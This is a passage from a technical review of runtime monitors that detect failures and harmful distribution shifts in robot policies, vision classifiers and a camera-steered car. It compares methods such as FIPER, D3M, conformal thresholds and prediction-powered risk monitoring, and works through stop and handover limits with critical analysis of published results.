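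Entropy works better here than variance because a robot may have several good options. Suppose half of a robot's sampled plans move the gripper 10 cm left to one block and half move it 10 cm right to another. The standard deviation is 10 cm, but the plans fall into only two bins, so the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. Now suppose a second robot has no clear plan, and its samples spread evenly over eight bins within 4 cm of the centre. The standard deviation is only 2.3 cm, but the entropy is ln 8, or 2.08.

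FIPER sums each score over a window of recent steps, giving η_O for observations and η_A for actions, and compares each sum with a threshold derived from successful runs. It predicts failure when

η_O > γ_O and η_A > γ_A

A policy that still acts decisively in an unfamiliar scene may well be handling it. Hesitation can occur even in familiar scenes, where it may only reflect differences among the human demonstrations used to train the policy.

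The team tested FIPER on five tasks. Three were simulated: sorting blocks, stacking blocks and PushT. In the other two, real robots folded a rope into a pretzel shape and pushed a chair under a table. The test data included changes meant to cause failures, such as new block sizes, a twisted rope and different starting positions for the chair. Three of the monitors below, PCA-kmeans, logpZO and the distillation score, use only observations. PCA-kmeans measures the distance to the nearest cluster of embeddings from successful runs. The table gives balanced accuracy, except in the last row, which gives the average time of correct alarms as a share of the maximum episode length.

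| Task | PCA-kmeans | logpZO | Distillation | Action entropy | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| PushT | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Folding a pretzel | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
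| Time of alarm | 9% | 35% | 18% | 25% | 30% |

FIPER has the highest average accuracy and gives earlier warnings than logpZO, the most accurate observation-only monitor. PCA-kmeans warns even earlier, but it stopped 76% of successful runs.

The averages make the case for combining the two scores look stronger than it is. On the three simulated tasks, with 1,500 test runs in total, FIPER was never more than 0.01 better than action entropy alone. Its advantage comes from the two real tasks, which had 20 test runs each. Ten of the pretzel runs failed, so a single run changes balanced accuracy on that task by 0.05. *EgoOddball* found that a timer did at least as well as FIPER on four of the five tasks. Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its results on these same tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat too high.

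Requiring both warnings reduces false alarms. The table compares this rule with a single-warning rule, for thresholds that stay constant during a run and thresholds that vary with time.

| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both warnings | Constant | 59% | 13% |
| Either warning | Constant | 93% | 57% |
| Both warnings | Varying | 91% | 35% |
| Either warning | Varying | 100% | 95% |

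The main results use the preferred version, shown in the third row, which still interrupts about one in three successful runs. Römer and colleagues suggest using the "either" rule when a failure could injure someone or damage expensive equipment.

On average, both scores were higher for failures in unchanged set-ups than for successes in changed ones, as a failure detector's scores should be. This is surprising for the distillation score, which measures only unfamiliarity. It probably happens because the score was trained on successful runs, so a run that starts to go wrong looks unfamiliar even if nobody altered the scene. In the pretzel task, a twisted rope looked normal at first and sprang back only after the robot had laid part of it down. Training on successful runs may also explain why the distillation score reached 0.70 on stacking, where a perfect detector of changed set-ups would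 reach only 0.59.

FIPER will still miss failures in which the policy acts decisively. If the robot moves steadily towards the wrong box, the action entropy stays low and FIPER raises no alarm, no matter how unfamiliar the scene is.

### Disagreement between models

Suppose two networks steer equally well in daylight. If they choose different angles for the same dusk frame, at least one of them is wrong, and nobody needs to know the right angle to see this. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this idea to detect harmful shifts in batches of data. Their method, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), has three steps:

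1. Train a classifier whose last layer gives a probability distribution over possible outputs instead of a single set of values. The classifier's official answer is the class with the highest average probability.
2. Draw a batch of m familiar inputs that the classifier did not train on. Sample K alternative sets of answers from the last layer, find the share of answers in each set that differ from the official ones, and record the largest share. Repeat this for many batches.
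3. In operation, calculate the same number for a batch of new inputs, and raise an alarm if it falls in the top share α of the recorded values.

Written out, the recorded number is

φ = max over k of (1/m) Σ 1[ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ]

where ȳᵢ is the official answer for input i and ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the answer in the k-th sampled set. If the top tenth of recorded values starts at 0.25, a batch of 20 frames causes an alarm when some sampled set differs from the official answers on at least five frames. After calibration, the method needs neither correct answers nor training data. This suits hospitals, which may not be allowed to keep patient records for monitoring.

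Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to increase errors. Two moved a model between hospitals, one for heart disease and one for finding cancer in tissue images (Camelyon17). The third replaced CIFAR-10's test images with CIFAR-10.1, a later collection that differs only subtly. The table shows the share of 50-input batches that caused an alarm, with α at 10%.

| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
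|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Classifier trained to tell the samples apart | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

CIFAR-10.1 is an example of a whole dataset on which failure occurs close to the training conditions. The first three methods, which look for a difference between the distributions, raised alarms on it less often than the 10% expected from unchanged data. The two methods based on disagreement detected most of the batches. Detectron, an earlier method, trains new models during operation to disagree on the new batch while still agreeing on the training data. It detected more than D3M in six of the nine combinations of dataset and batch size, but it needs the training data and a round of training for each check. D3M's results also varied widely, with a standard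 deviation of 33 percentage points in its detection rate on heart disease across ten repetitions.

By contrast, a shift in hospital records did little harm. A model that predicts death within 14 days, trained on patients from before 2018, lost little or no accuracy in later years. D3M rarely raised an alarm on the later records, and its false-alarm rate was low compared with the other methods. Accuracy fell clearly when a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was tested on increasing shares of other age groups, and every method detected that change.

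The theory behind D3M covers classifiers that choose between two answers, and it assumes that the correct answer for an input never changes. Let ε be the error rate allowed on familiar data, and let κ be the most by which the probability of any event can differ between familiar and new data. Nguyen and colleagues state that if the rate of disagreement with another accurate classifier rises by at least 2(κ + ε), this proves that errors have increased. But disagreement is an event, so by the definition of κ its rate can't rise by more than κ. The condition can therefore never hold, so this part of the result can't be used to show that errors have increased.

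If the true rule is among the classifiers that training could have produced, any loss of accuracy comes with a rise in disagreement between the deployed classifier and some accurate alternative. This is because the true rule is itself such an alternative, and the deployed classifier disagrees with it more often as its accuracy falls. But disagreement can also rise without any loss of accuracy. Suppose the car's network steers well at dusk, while another that is equally good by day does not. The two will disagree, and D3M may raise an alarm even though the car is steering well. D3M detects that the training data no longer determines the answer. Its guarantee against false alarms covers only shifts under which no accurate alternative disagrees more than before.

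D3M can also miss a harmful shift. It compares the largest disagreement on new data with the largest on familiar data. If accurate classifiers already disagree a lot on familiar data, the maximum may not rise even when some of them disagree more on new data. Larger batches don't fix this problem, but a more accurate classifier makes it less likely.

New classes are harder to detect, because every network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks might call a dog a cat, leaving no disagreement. Li and colleagues make a related objection to all methods that rely on disagreement. With more training data, the models that fit it become more alike and disagree less, even though foreign inputs are as different from the training data as before.

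The practical version of D3M departs from the theory to get more varied answers. Only the last layer varies, so the sampled answers would otherwise mostly agree with the official ones. D3M therefore flattens the predicted probabilities and draws each answer at random from them. The chance that a drawn answer differs from the official one is then roughly one minus the probability of the official class. This ties φ closely to average confidence, so growing overconfidence would probably distort D3M's results too.

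In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) proposes another way to ignore irrelevant shifts in tabular data. The method calculates how much each feature contributed to each prediction and compares these contributions between training data and new data. If the model doesn't use the odometer reading, for example, that feature's contribution stays at zero, so drift in the reading causes no alarm. Like D3M, the method can't detect a pure concept shift such as the reversed steering motor.

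### What distance still contributes

Distance measures can detect some problems earlier than the other signals. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a robot monitor that combines an OOD detector with a failure detector. When the researchers tested each detector alone on two simulated tasks, fitting nuts and threading, the failure detector detected subtle changes at critical moments that the OOD detector could miss, while the OOD detector detected unfamiliar states that were not yet failures but could lead to them. In the comparison by Römer and colleagues, the distillation score also raised alarms earlier than FIPER, but was less accurate.

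Adding distance to another score doesn't always help. Li and colleagues added Mahalanobis distance to a confidence score, which improved results on Textures for some networks but had no clear benefit on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Both scores use the same embedding, so if a dog's embedding resembles a cat's, both are likely to miss the dog. Dario and colleagues combined runway monitors that used more varied information, such as the aircraft's position and the image's brightness, which may be why the monitors caught rather different errors.

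Distance can also show when calibration data is no longer a good basis for a system's limits, even if distance predicts errors poorly. FIPER's thresholds, D3M's recorded values and any table of error rates by confidence all come from calibration data. Suppose engineers find that a car errs on 2% of confident frames in daylight. If the evening frames lie far from the calibration set, the engineers no longer have grounds for relying on the 2% figure, whether or not the car is making more errors. A cautious system would then fall back on a stricter limit. A short distance doesn't prove that the 2% still holds, because of concept shift.

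Engineers can also use distance after the fact to find out what the training data lacks. Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring over several timescales, from a sudden lighting failure in a warehouse to the slow growth of plants around a farm robot. They suggest that a detected shift can trigger retraining of both the model and its OOD detector, along with a review of the safety case. Far successes are useful here too. Once engineers have checked the 171 runs in which the robot coped with different blocks and boxes, they can add those runs to the reference data so that similar ones no longer cause alarms.

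## Setting the limit at which the system must stop

Engineers must choose the distance from training conditions, or the expected error rate, at which a car has to stop. They can find this limit with tests that make the system fail, calculate it from the harm that errors and stops cause, or set it so that needless stops stay below a chosen rate.

### A handover limit for a simulated car

Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, applied the whole process to a camera-steered car. A conventional controller drove around two circuits in a driving simulator while the software saved each camera image with its steering angle, producing 20,061 images of one circuit and 1,394 of the other. Neural networks then predicted the angle from the image.

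Sikar and Garcez imitated changes in light by adding the same number, from −120 to +120 in steps of one, to every pixel value in an image. Pixel values run from 0 to 255. They plotted the network's predicted steering angles against the recorded ones. At +120 the network was clearly no longer steering, and at +80 it could barely follow the track. Darker images gave similar results. They therefore put the limit of safe operation between 40 and 80, and treated shifts of up to 40 in either direction as safe.

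A car on the road can't measure how far the light has shifted each pixel, so the researchers converted this range into a distance between images. They compared the histogram of one image's pixel values with the histograms of its shifted copies. At a shift of 40, about 40% of the histogram still overlapped. They then drew 50 random pairs of images from the smaller circuit, shifted the second image in each pair, and set limits for three distances. In use, the system would compare each camera image with a random training image and hand control to a human operator if the distance crossed the limit.

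The published tables show 20 of the 50 pairs. Each pair includes a darker and a brighter version at every size of shift, so there are 40 images with a shift of 80 and 40 with a shift of 40. The counts below come from applying the limits to these images. Relative entropy is another name for Kullback-Leibler divergence.

| Distance | Condition for continuing | Rejected at a shift of 80 | Rejected at a shift of 40 |
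|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram intersection | Above 0.40 | 40 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Relative entropy | Below 0.60 | 40 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.30 or less | 40 of 40 | 22 of 40 |

One of the 15 images in the first row has an intersection of exactly 0.40, which the rule doesn't accept. The perfect results at a shift of 80 are not an independent test, because Sikar and Garcez looked at these values when they chose the limits. The results at a shift of 40 are a more serious problem, because even the most lenient rule rejects more than a third of the images they call safe. A car that handed over control at the first rejected image would not drive itself for long. Sikar and Garcez considered all three distances adequate and preferred histogram intersection because it needs the least computation. On these pairs, it also causes the fewest needless handovers.

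The rule rejects so many safe images because two images of the track differ even in the same light. Without any shift, the histogram intersections for these pairs ranged from 0.61 to 0.92. In half of the pairs, a shift of 40 in one direction made the two images more alike. The intersections therefore ranged from 0.26 to 0.72 at a shift of 40 and from 0.15 to 0.38 at a shift of 80, so no single limit separates the two groups. A limit of 0.25 would accept all 40 images with the smaller shift, but also 12 of the 40 with the larger one. Comparing each camera image with many training images would probably help, because the result would depend less on which training image the system drew.

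The safe range is also uncertain. Sikar and Garcez judged it by eye from a plot. They also used saved images, so a wrong steering angle never changed what the camera recorded next. On a real road, a small error moves the car slightly off course, and the next image may be less like the training images. The range in which the car can drive safely could therefore be narrower than the range in which its predictions look right.

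### Weighing an error against a stop

The choice between 0.40 and 0.25 depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose every image with a shift of 80 is dangerous and shifts of 40 and 80 are equally common. The limit of 0.40 then causes 15 needless handovers for every 12 dangerous images that the limit of 0.25 lets through, so 0.40 is better if a miss does more than 1.25 times as much harm as a needless handover. If shifts of 40 are 100 times as common as shifts of 80, a miss has to do more than 125 times as much harm for 0.40 to be better.

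The general rule compares the expected harm of continuing with that of the fallback, as in the earlier example of a motorway and a car park. Let p(s) be the chance of a harmful error in the next minute at distance s, let H be the harm from such an error, and let F be the expected harm from the fallback. The system should continue while

p(s) · H < F

so the limit on the chance of an error is F/H. The earlier example used a fixed loss for each stop, but a fallback can also go wrong. A driver may not be ready to take over, and a car that stops in a live lane may be hit from behind. If c is the cost of the interruption and q is the chance that the fallback leads to an accident with the same harm H, then F = c + qH.

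Suppose an accident counts as 1,000 units of harm and an interruption as 1, and that 0.4% of handovers lead to an accident. Then the expected harm of a handover is F = 1 + 0.004 × 1,000 = 5, and the car should hand over when its chance of an accident in the next minute, if it keeps driving, exceeds 5 / 1,000, or 0.5%. The table applies this to invented figures for a year of driving.

| Distance | Share of minutes | Chance of an accident per minute | Harm if the car continues | Harm if it hands over |
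|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 70% | 0.01% | 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20% | 0.1% | 1 | 5 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 8% | 0.8% | 8 | 5 |
| Above 0.6 | 2% | 5% | 50 | 5 |

Continuing does less harm than handing over until the distance reaches 0.4. We can check this limit by adding up the expected harm per minute over all four bands. The total is 1.91 units if the car never hands over, 1.01 with a limit of 0.6, 0.77 with a limit of 0.4, and 1.57 with a limit of 0.2.

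The limit should be looser when the fallback is worse. If the driver has fallen asleep and F rises to 20, the car should keep driving at distances between 0.4 and 0.6, even though it is no less likely to have an accident there than before. Leaving qH out of the calculation would make F equal to 1 and set the limit at 0.1%, which is five times too strict for an attentive driver and twenty times too strict for the sleeping one.

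Both sides of the comparison must cover the same period. At 30 frames per second, an error rate of 0.01% per frame gives a 16% chance of at least one error in a minute, if errors on different frames are independent. In practice, errors tend to occur on consecutive frames, and many isolated errors do no harm, so engineers have to measure harmful errors per minute or model how frame errors lead to them.

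The calculation also treats p(s) as known. If engineers have recorded 300 minutes at distances between 0.2 and 0.4 without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as 1% per minute at 95% confidence. This is above the limit of 0.5%, so they would need about 600 minutes without an accident to show that the car should continue. A single limit on distance works only if p(s) rises with distance. If the car drives worse in familiar rain than in unfamiliar snow, the best rule has to use something besides distance.

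### Conformal thresholds

Engineers often have few recorded failures and no agreed figure for the harm from an accident. They can still limit how often the system stops unnecessarily, using only data from successful runs. Recent work on robots usually does this with a method called conformal prediction.

The simplest version starts with n successful calibration runs and records the highest score that each run reached. Engineers choose α, the largest acceptable chance of a false alarm on a successful run, sort the n scores from lowest to highest, and set the limit at number

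k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

in the list, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and α = 5%, k is 95, so the limit is the 95th lowest score.

The guarantee assumes that the new successful run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 runs is equally likely. The new run's highest score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 highest scores, one from each run. It exceeds the limit only if it ranks in the top n + 1 − k, here the top 5 out of 100. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most α, whatever the score measures and however its values are distributed. This bound covers every check during the run because it is based on the run's highest score.

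A small calibration set restricts the choice of α. With ten runs, setting the limit at the highest score gives a false-alarm rate of 1/11, or 9.1%. A stricter target would require k = 11, but there is no eleventh score, so the only limit that meets the target is one that never raises an alarm. A target of 5% needs at least 19 runs.

Such a guarantee does not limit misses. Suppose a monitor ignores the robot and outputs one random number per run. With enough calibration runs and α = 5%, it stops 5% of successful runs, as guaranteed, but also only 5% of failed ones. How many failures a monitor catches depends on how well its score separates them from successes, and engineers can measure that only with failed runs.

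Scores that measure distance from the training data often rise during a robot's run, even a successful one, so a fixed limit can be too loose at the start and too strict at the end. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* and several related methods use a limit that changes with time. In the simplest version, engineers average the successful runs' scores at each moment to get a curve μ_t. They then find the largest amount by which each calibration run rose above the curve, take the conformal quantile b of these amounts, and set the alarm to go off when a new run's score exceeds μ_t + b. The false-alarm rate still applies to whole runs, provided that engineers use different runs to draw the curve and to choose b.

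*Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) sets such limits for a monitor that tracks the objects in a robot's workspace. It leaves out the correction that turns n into n + 1 and therefore calls its levels approximate. The monitor flagged between 0.2% and 3% of normal time steps with α at 5%, and only 10% to 15% with α at 99%. The paper concludes that the chosen level does not match the observed rate. Part of the mismatch arises because the paper counts flagged time steps, while α limits the share of successful runs with at least one alarm, and a run can have an alarm on one step out of hundreds.

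Their results also show how much performance can depend on α. One of their two scores, which compares each object's path with expert demonstrations, worked best with α between 5% and 15%. The other, which predicts where the objects will move next, became competitive only with α between 85% and 99%. The main comparison of calibrated monitors averages over α from 80% to 95%, where the guarantee would allow false alarms on most successful runs. An operator who could accept false alarms on only one run in twenty would learn little from that average.

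### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

The guarantee no longer holds once a robot moves to a new kitchen. Suppose the highest score in each successful run follows a normal distribution, and engineers set the limit for a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the new kitchen the robot still succeeds, but unfamiliar furniture raises every score by the same amount, so more than 5% of successful runs exceed the limit and trigger false alarms.

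| Rise in the scores of successful runs | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 1 standard deviation | 26% |
| 1.5 standard deviations | 44% |

If the scores fell by one standard deviation instead, the false-alarm rate would be only 0.4%. An operator who judged the monitor by its needless stops would think it was excellent, but it would probably miss more failures, because the scores for failures may have fallen too.

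Experiments with robots have produced similar false-alarm rates. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, set conformal limits from 20 successful runs per task in simulation and 10 on a real robot arm. They then tested the monitors in changed conditions, such as a table with fruit or a pan in the background. The flow-based score logpZO and random network distillation, which both measure how unfamiliar the robot's observations are, raised false alarms on 42% and 46% of successful runs, respectively.

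The team's own score measures how much two copies of the robot's policy, fine-tuned separately from the same starting point, disagree about the next movements. Its false-alarm rate was 19%. Monitors with the same α would have had similar false-alarm rates if the test runs had been exchangeable with the calibration runs, so the gap between 19% and 46% suggests that the new objects raised the distance scores of successful runs much more than they raised disagreement. Balanced accuracy was 0.72 for disagreement and 0.64 for logpZO. If these averages cover the same runs as the false-alarm rates, disagreement detected about 63% of failures and logpZO about 70%, so the whole advantage of disagreement came from fewer needless stops.

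New tasks can weaken detectors in a similar way. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports results for the OpenVLA policy on ten simulated household tasks, some of them reserved for testing. On the reserved tasks, the balanced accuracy of Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.670 to 0.513, close to chance. Nearest-neighbour distance fell from 0.758 to 0.639, and logpZO from 0.658 to 0.545. These figures don't show whether accuracy fell because the limit no longer fit or because the score no longer distinguished failures from successes.

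An obvious remedy is to calibrate on runs that more closely resemble the expected conditions. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SAFECAST* with an existing detector, SAFE. SAFE is a small network that uses a robot policy's internal values to estimate whether the current run will fail. It learns from runs labelled as successes or failures and raises an alarm when its estimate exceeds a conformal limit that varies with time.

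The team created altered versions of ordinary tasks. They placed a soft toy or a marker pen beside the cube the robot had to pick up, changed the background, or reworded the instruction to use "grab". They reran the policy under these conditions and added the runs to SAFE's training data, its calibration data, or both. The test conditions differed more from the ordinary tasks, with new objects, new tasks, clutter and changed lighting.

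The table gives F1 for two policies on a real robot arm, π0 and π0-FAST, and for two in simulation. It also includes a rule that predicts failure on every run. Each figure is an average over nine values of α from 10% to 90%.

| Method | π0, real | π0-FAST, real | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
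| Altered runs in calibration only | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Altered runs in training only | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Altered runs in both | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

Altered runs helped mainly when the detector was trained on them, so improving the score mattered more in these tests than improving the limit. Using altered runs only to reset the limit raised F1 by at most 0.04. Once the training data included them, adding them to the calibration data made almost no difference for three of the policies and lowered F1 for π0 on the real robot. That setup had very little calibration data, with 14 successful ordinary runs and 9 successful altered ones.

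For that robot, predicting failure every time had a higher F1 than any of the detectors. About 58% of its test runs failed, so a constant alarm catches every failure and is right more often than not. An F1 of 0.58 is therefore weak evidence that a detector works, since an alarm that would stop the robot from ever finishing a task scores higher. Averaging over α also includes settings that no operator would choose, and one well-chosen α could do better than the average.

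Rajaprakash and colleagues also report AUROC, which altered calibration runs improved more. For the real π0 robot, it rose from 0.26 to 0.34 with altered runs in calibration only and to 0.38 with altered runs in both. The team calculated the area from the detection and false-alarm rates at the different values of α, so it is not on the usual AUROC scale. The rule that always predicts failure scores 0, so values below 0.5 do not mean worse than chance.

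Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that adding altered runs does not restore the guarantee. If half the calibration runs are ordinary and half are altered, the resulting limit might stop 1% of successful ordinary runs and 9% of successful altered ones. The average is the intended 5%, but a robot that works only in altered conditions would have a false-alarm rate of 9%. In conditions unlike either group, the rate could be anything. Engineers could set a separate limit for each condition they can recognise, such as day and night, but with a 5% target, each limit would need at least 19 successful runs of its own.

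### Why repeated checks need a wider margin

A conformal limit with α = 5% allows a false alarm on one successful run in twenty for as long as the system is in service. That may be acceptable when an alarm ends a single run, but not when it takes a whole fleet off the road for retraining. A fleet that makes twenty successful trips a day would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm on the first day. For fleet-wide alarms, engineers therefore want to limit the chance of ever raising a false one.

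Repeating an ordinary statistical test raises the overall chance of a false alarm above the level set for a single test. With independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm after k tests is 1 − 0.95^k, which exceeds one half by the fourteenth test. The chance grows more slowly if engineers test all the data collected so far instead of only the latest batch, because successive tests share most of their data. Even then, a two-sided test at the 5% level, repeated after each of ten equal batches, has about a 19% chance of a false alarm. With unlimited repetition, a false alarm becomes certain.

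One solution is to divide the permitted chance among all future checks. Suppose engineers will accept a total chance δ of ever being misled. They can give check number t a share of δ/(t(t + 1)), because 1/(1 × 2) + 1/(2 × 3) + 1/(3 × 4) and so on add up to 1. If each check adds one labelled frame, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of

w_t = √( ln(t(t + 1)/δ) / (2t) )

around the observed average error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average never exceeds the observed one by more than this margin, at any check. The same statement holds for errors in the other direction. The table compares the margin with one that is valid for a single check planned in advance, for δ = 5%.

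| Labelled frames | Margin for one planned check | Margin for every check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 points | 24.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 9.2 points |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 3.3 points |

With the wider margin, engineers can check the evidence after every frame and stop whenever it is strong enough, without deciding beforehand when to check.

### Comparing the running error with the normal error

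Risk monitoring uses such margins to detect harmful shifts, which are those that raise the error rate by more than a stated tolerance. Risk here means the average loss, which is the error rate if each error counts as 1. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends a version that Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed in 2022.

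Let R₀ be the risk in normal conditions, and let R̄_t be the average of the risks at the first t time steps in service. Engineers choose a tolerance ε and want an alarm if R̄_t exceeds R₀ + ε. They don't know either risk exactly, so they calculate two bounds:

- U₀, an upper bound on the normal risk, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ_S. With n₀ labelled calibration examples, it can be the observed risk plus √(ln(1/δ_S) / (2n₀)).
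- L_t, a lower bound on the running risk, which holds at all time steps together with probability at least 1 − δ_T.

The monitor raises an alarm when

L_t > U₀ + ε

This means even a favourable reading of the data in service is worse than an unfavourable reading of the calibration data plus the tolerance. If no harmful shift has occurred, an alarm is possible only when at least one bound is wrong, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T.

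Suppose the car's network errs on 2% of 1,000 calibration frames. With δ_S = 5%, U₀ is 5.9%, and a tolerance of five percentage points puts the alarm line at 10.9%. If the network then errs on 20% of labelled frames in service, the simple margin above triggers an alarm after about 1,000 of those frames. The margin for a single planned check would trigger it after about 180, but the guarantee would no longer hold if that margin were used at every frame. Zhang and colleagues use a more refined margin that shrinks faster when the measured risk varies little from step to step. Calibrating on 10,000 frames would also help, by lowering the alarm line to 8.2%.

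The monitor reacts slowly after a long quiet period because it uses a running average. If the network's error rate is 2% for 600 time steps and then jumps to 20%, the true running average takes another 231 steps to rise above 7%, the normal rate plus the tolerance. If the jump comes after 10,000 quiet steps, the average takes 3,847 steps to pass that level. The statistical margin adds a further delay. Engineers can restart the average periodically, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so they have to divide δ_T among the restarts. Zhang and colleagues intend the method for lasting deterioration and distinguish it from methods that look for brief violations.

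This monitor responds directly to errors, unlike a distance. It would detect the reversed steering motor from the earlier example, even though that fault leaves every camera image unchanged, and it would not react to a change in brightness that the network handles well. However, it needs correct answers for some of the data the system receives in service.

### Using unlabelled data to shorten the delay

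Labels are usually scarce, while unlabelled inputs arrive all the time. Prediction-powered risk monitoring, the method that Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses both. A second model, here called the helper, supplies a guess at the correct answer for every input. The guesses may be wrong, so the method uses the labelled inputs to measure and remove the resulting bias. At each time step it estimates the risk as

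R̂ = η · A + B − η · C

where

- A is the monitored model's average loss on the unlabelled inputs, taking the helper's guesses as correct;
- B is its average loss on the labelled inputs, using the true labels;
- C is its average loss on the same labelled inputs, taking the helper's guesses as correct;
- η is a number that sets how much the estimate relies on the helper.

Suppose η = 1 and the car's network disagrees with the helper on 12% of the unlabelled frames. On the labelled frames, the network disagrees with the helper on 10% but errs on only 8%, so counting disagreements as errors overstates its error rate by two percentage points. The corrected estimate is 12% + 8% − 10% = 10%.

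A and C have the same expected value because both measure disagreement with the helper on inputs from the same conditions. They cancel on average, so the estimate has no systematic error even if the helper is poor. This requires the labelled inputs to be a random sample of those the system receives. If engineers label only the frames just before a driver took over, those frames will contain unusually many errors, and neither the estimate nor the guarantee will be valid.

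A good helper makes the estimate less variable. Suppose the true error rate and the rate of disagreement with the helper are both 20%, their correlation is 0.8, and each step brings one labelled frame and fifteen unlabelled ones. The best η is then 0.75, and it reduces the variance of the estimate from 0.160 to 0.064. But the estimate can then range from −η to 1 + η instead of from 0 to 1, which requires a larger margin. The method detects a shift sooner only if the reduction in variance outweighs the effect of the larger margin. Zhang and colleagues recalculate η as they go, using labelled and unlabelled data from the previous 60 steps. They never use the current step's data to choose that step's η, since that could bias the estimate.

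Tests of the method used one labelled and fifteen unlabelled inputs per step. In the first test, an image classifier received CIFAR-10 images with gradually increasing noise, and a much deeper network was the helper. In the second, a small language model answered questions, which from step 200 included harder ones that it couldn't answer correctly. A larger language model was the helper.

| Test | Risk passes the limit | Alarm with labels only | Alarm with the helper |
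|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
| Harder questions | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

The helper shortened the delay by about 20% for images and 12% for questions. A method that used no labels in service raised no alarm on the noisy images during the test. Better helpers gave earlier alarms on the questions. The average alarm ranged from step 509 with the weakest language model to step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. The image classifier could also act as its own helper, using the confidence it gave to each class. In that test, which measured a squared loss instead of plain errors, the alarm came at about step 760 instead of 790.

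These delays come with a lenient guarantee against false alarms. Unless they state otherwise, Zhang and colleagues allow a 25% total chance of a false alarm, with 20% for the running risk and 5% for the normal risk. A stricter guarantee would need wider margins and delay the alarms. In a separate test with no harmful shift and a target of 15%, the measured false-alarm rate stayed below the target at every step.

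Whether a delay of 160 steps is acceptable depends on how quickly labels arrive. In one of the team's other tests, a radio receiver regularly gets "pilot" signals whose content it already knows, so it can check its own decoding without human help. A camera-steered car doesn't get the correct steering angles while it drives itself. If people reviewed one random frame from the fleet every minute, 160 steps would take two hours and forty minutes. That could be soon enough to withdraw a faulty software update, but the car at dusk needs a decision before the next bend, so it has to rely on a limit for a score it can calculate without labels.

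## What the system does with the score

If a car's score crosses its limit at dusk, slowing down instead of stopping may be enough. At half the speed, the car travels half as far while it collects the next batch of frames, and it needs only a quarter of the braking distance. Like every other possible response, slowing down is safe only if something else still works.

| Response | Example | What it depends on |
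|---|---|---|
| Continue | The car keeps steering by camera | A score that rises when the network errs |
| Gather more data | The car collects another batch of frames | Time, and a safe way to drive meanwhile |
| Slow down or restrict the task | A robot arm leaves unfamiliar objects alone | A restricted task that is really less risky |
| Switch to a simpler controller | A drone lands without using its camera | Sensors that still work in these conditions |
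| Hand over to a person | The driver steers | A person who is available and has enough time |
| Stop | The car parks at the kerb | A safe place to stop, within reach |

Restricting the task can also bring conditions closer to the training data. In their paper on out-of-distribution data in robotics, Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that avoids aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data on how it will respond.

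### SafeML's three-way rule

The simplest rule with more than two outcomes comes from SafeML, the monitor that compares a batch of inputs with stored training distributions. It uses a lower limit τ₁ and a higher limit τ₂ on the batch's distance d:

- If d is below τ₁, the system trusts the classifier and stores the distance for later reports.
- If d is between τ₁ and τ₂, the system asks for more data.
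- If d is above τ₂, the system does something else, such as calling an operator.

The original paper by Aslansefat and colleagues describes a two-way version, in which a car either continues or, for example, asks the driver to take over.

More data helps when chance has pushed the distance above τ₁. The smallest significant Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance falls from 0.12 for a batch of 120 frames to 0.06 for 480. But the extra 360 frames take 12 seconds to collect, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 167 metres. Slowing to 20 km/h reduces this to 67 metres, so it makes sense to slow the car when requesting more data.

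If the true distance lies between the two limits, a larger batch will only confirm this. Designers therefore need a rule for when to stop collecting data. For example, if the measured distance is still above τ₁ after the second measurement, they could treat it as if it were above τ₂.

### Separate limits for stopping and resuming

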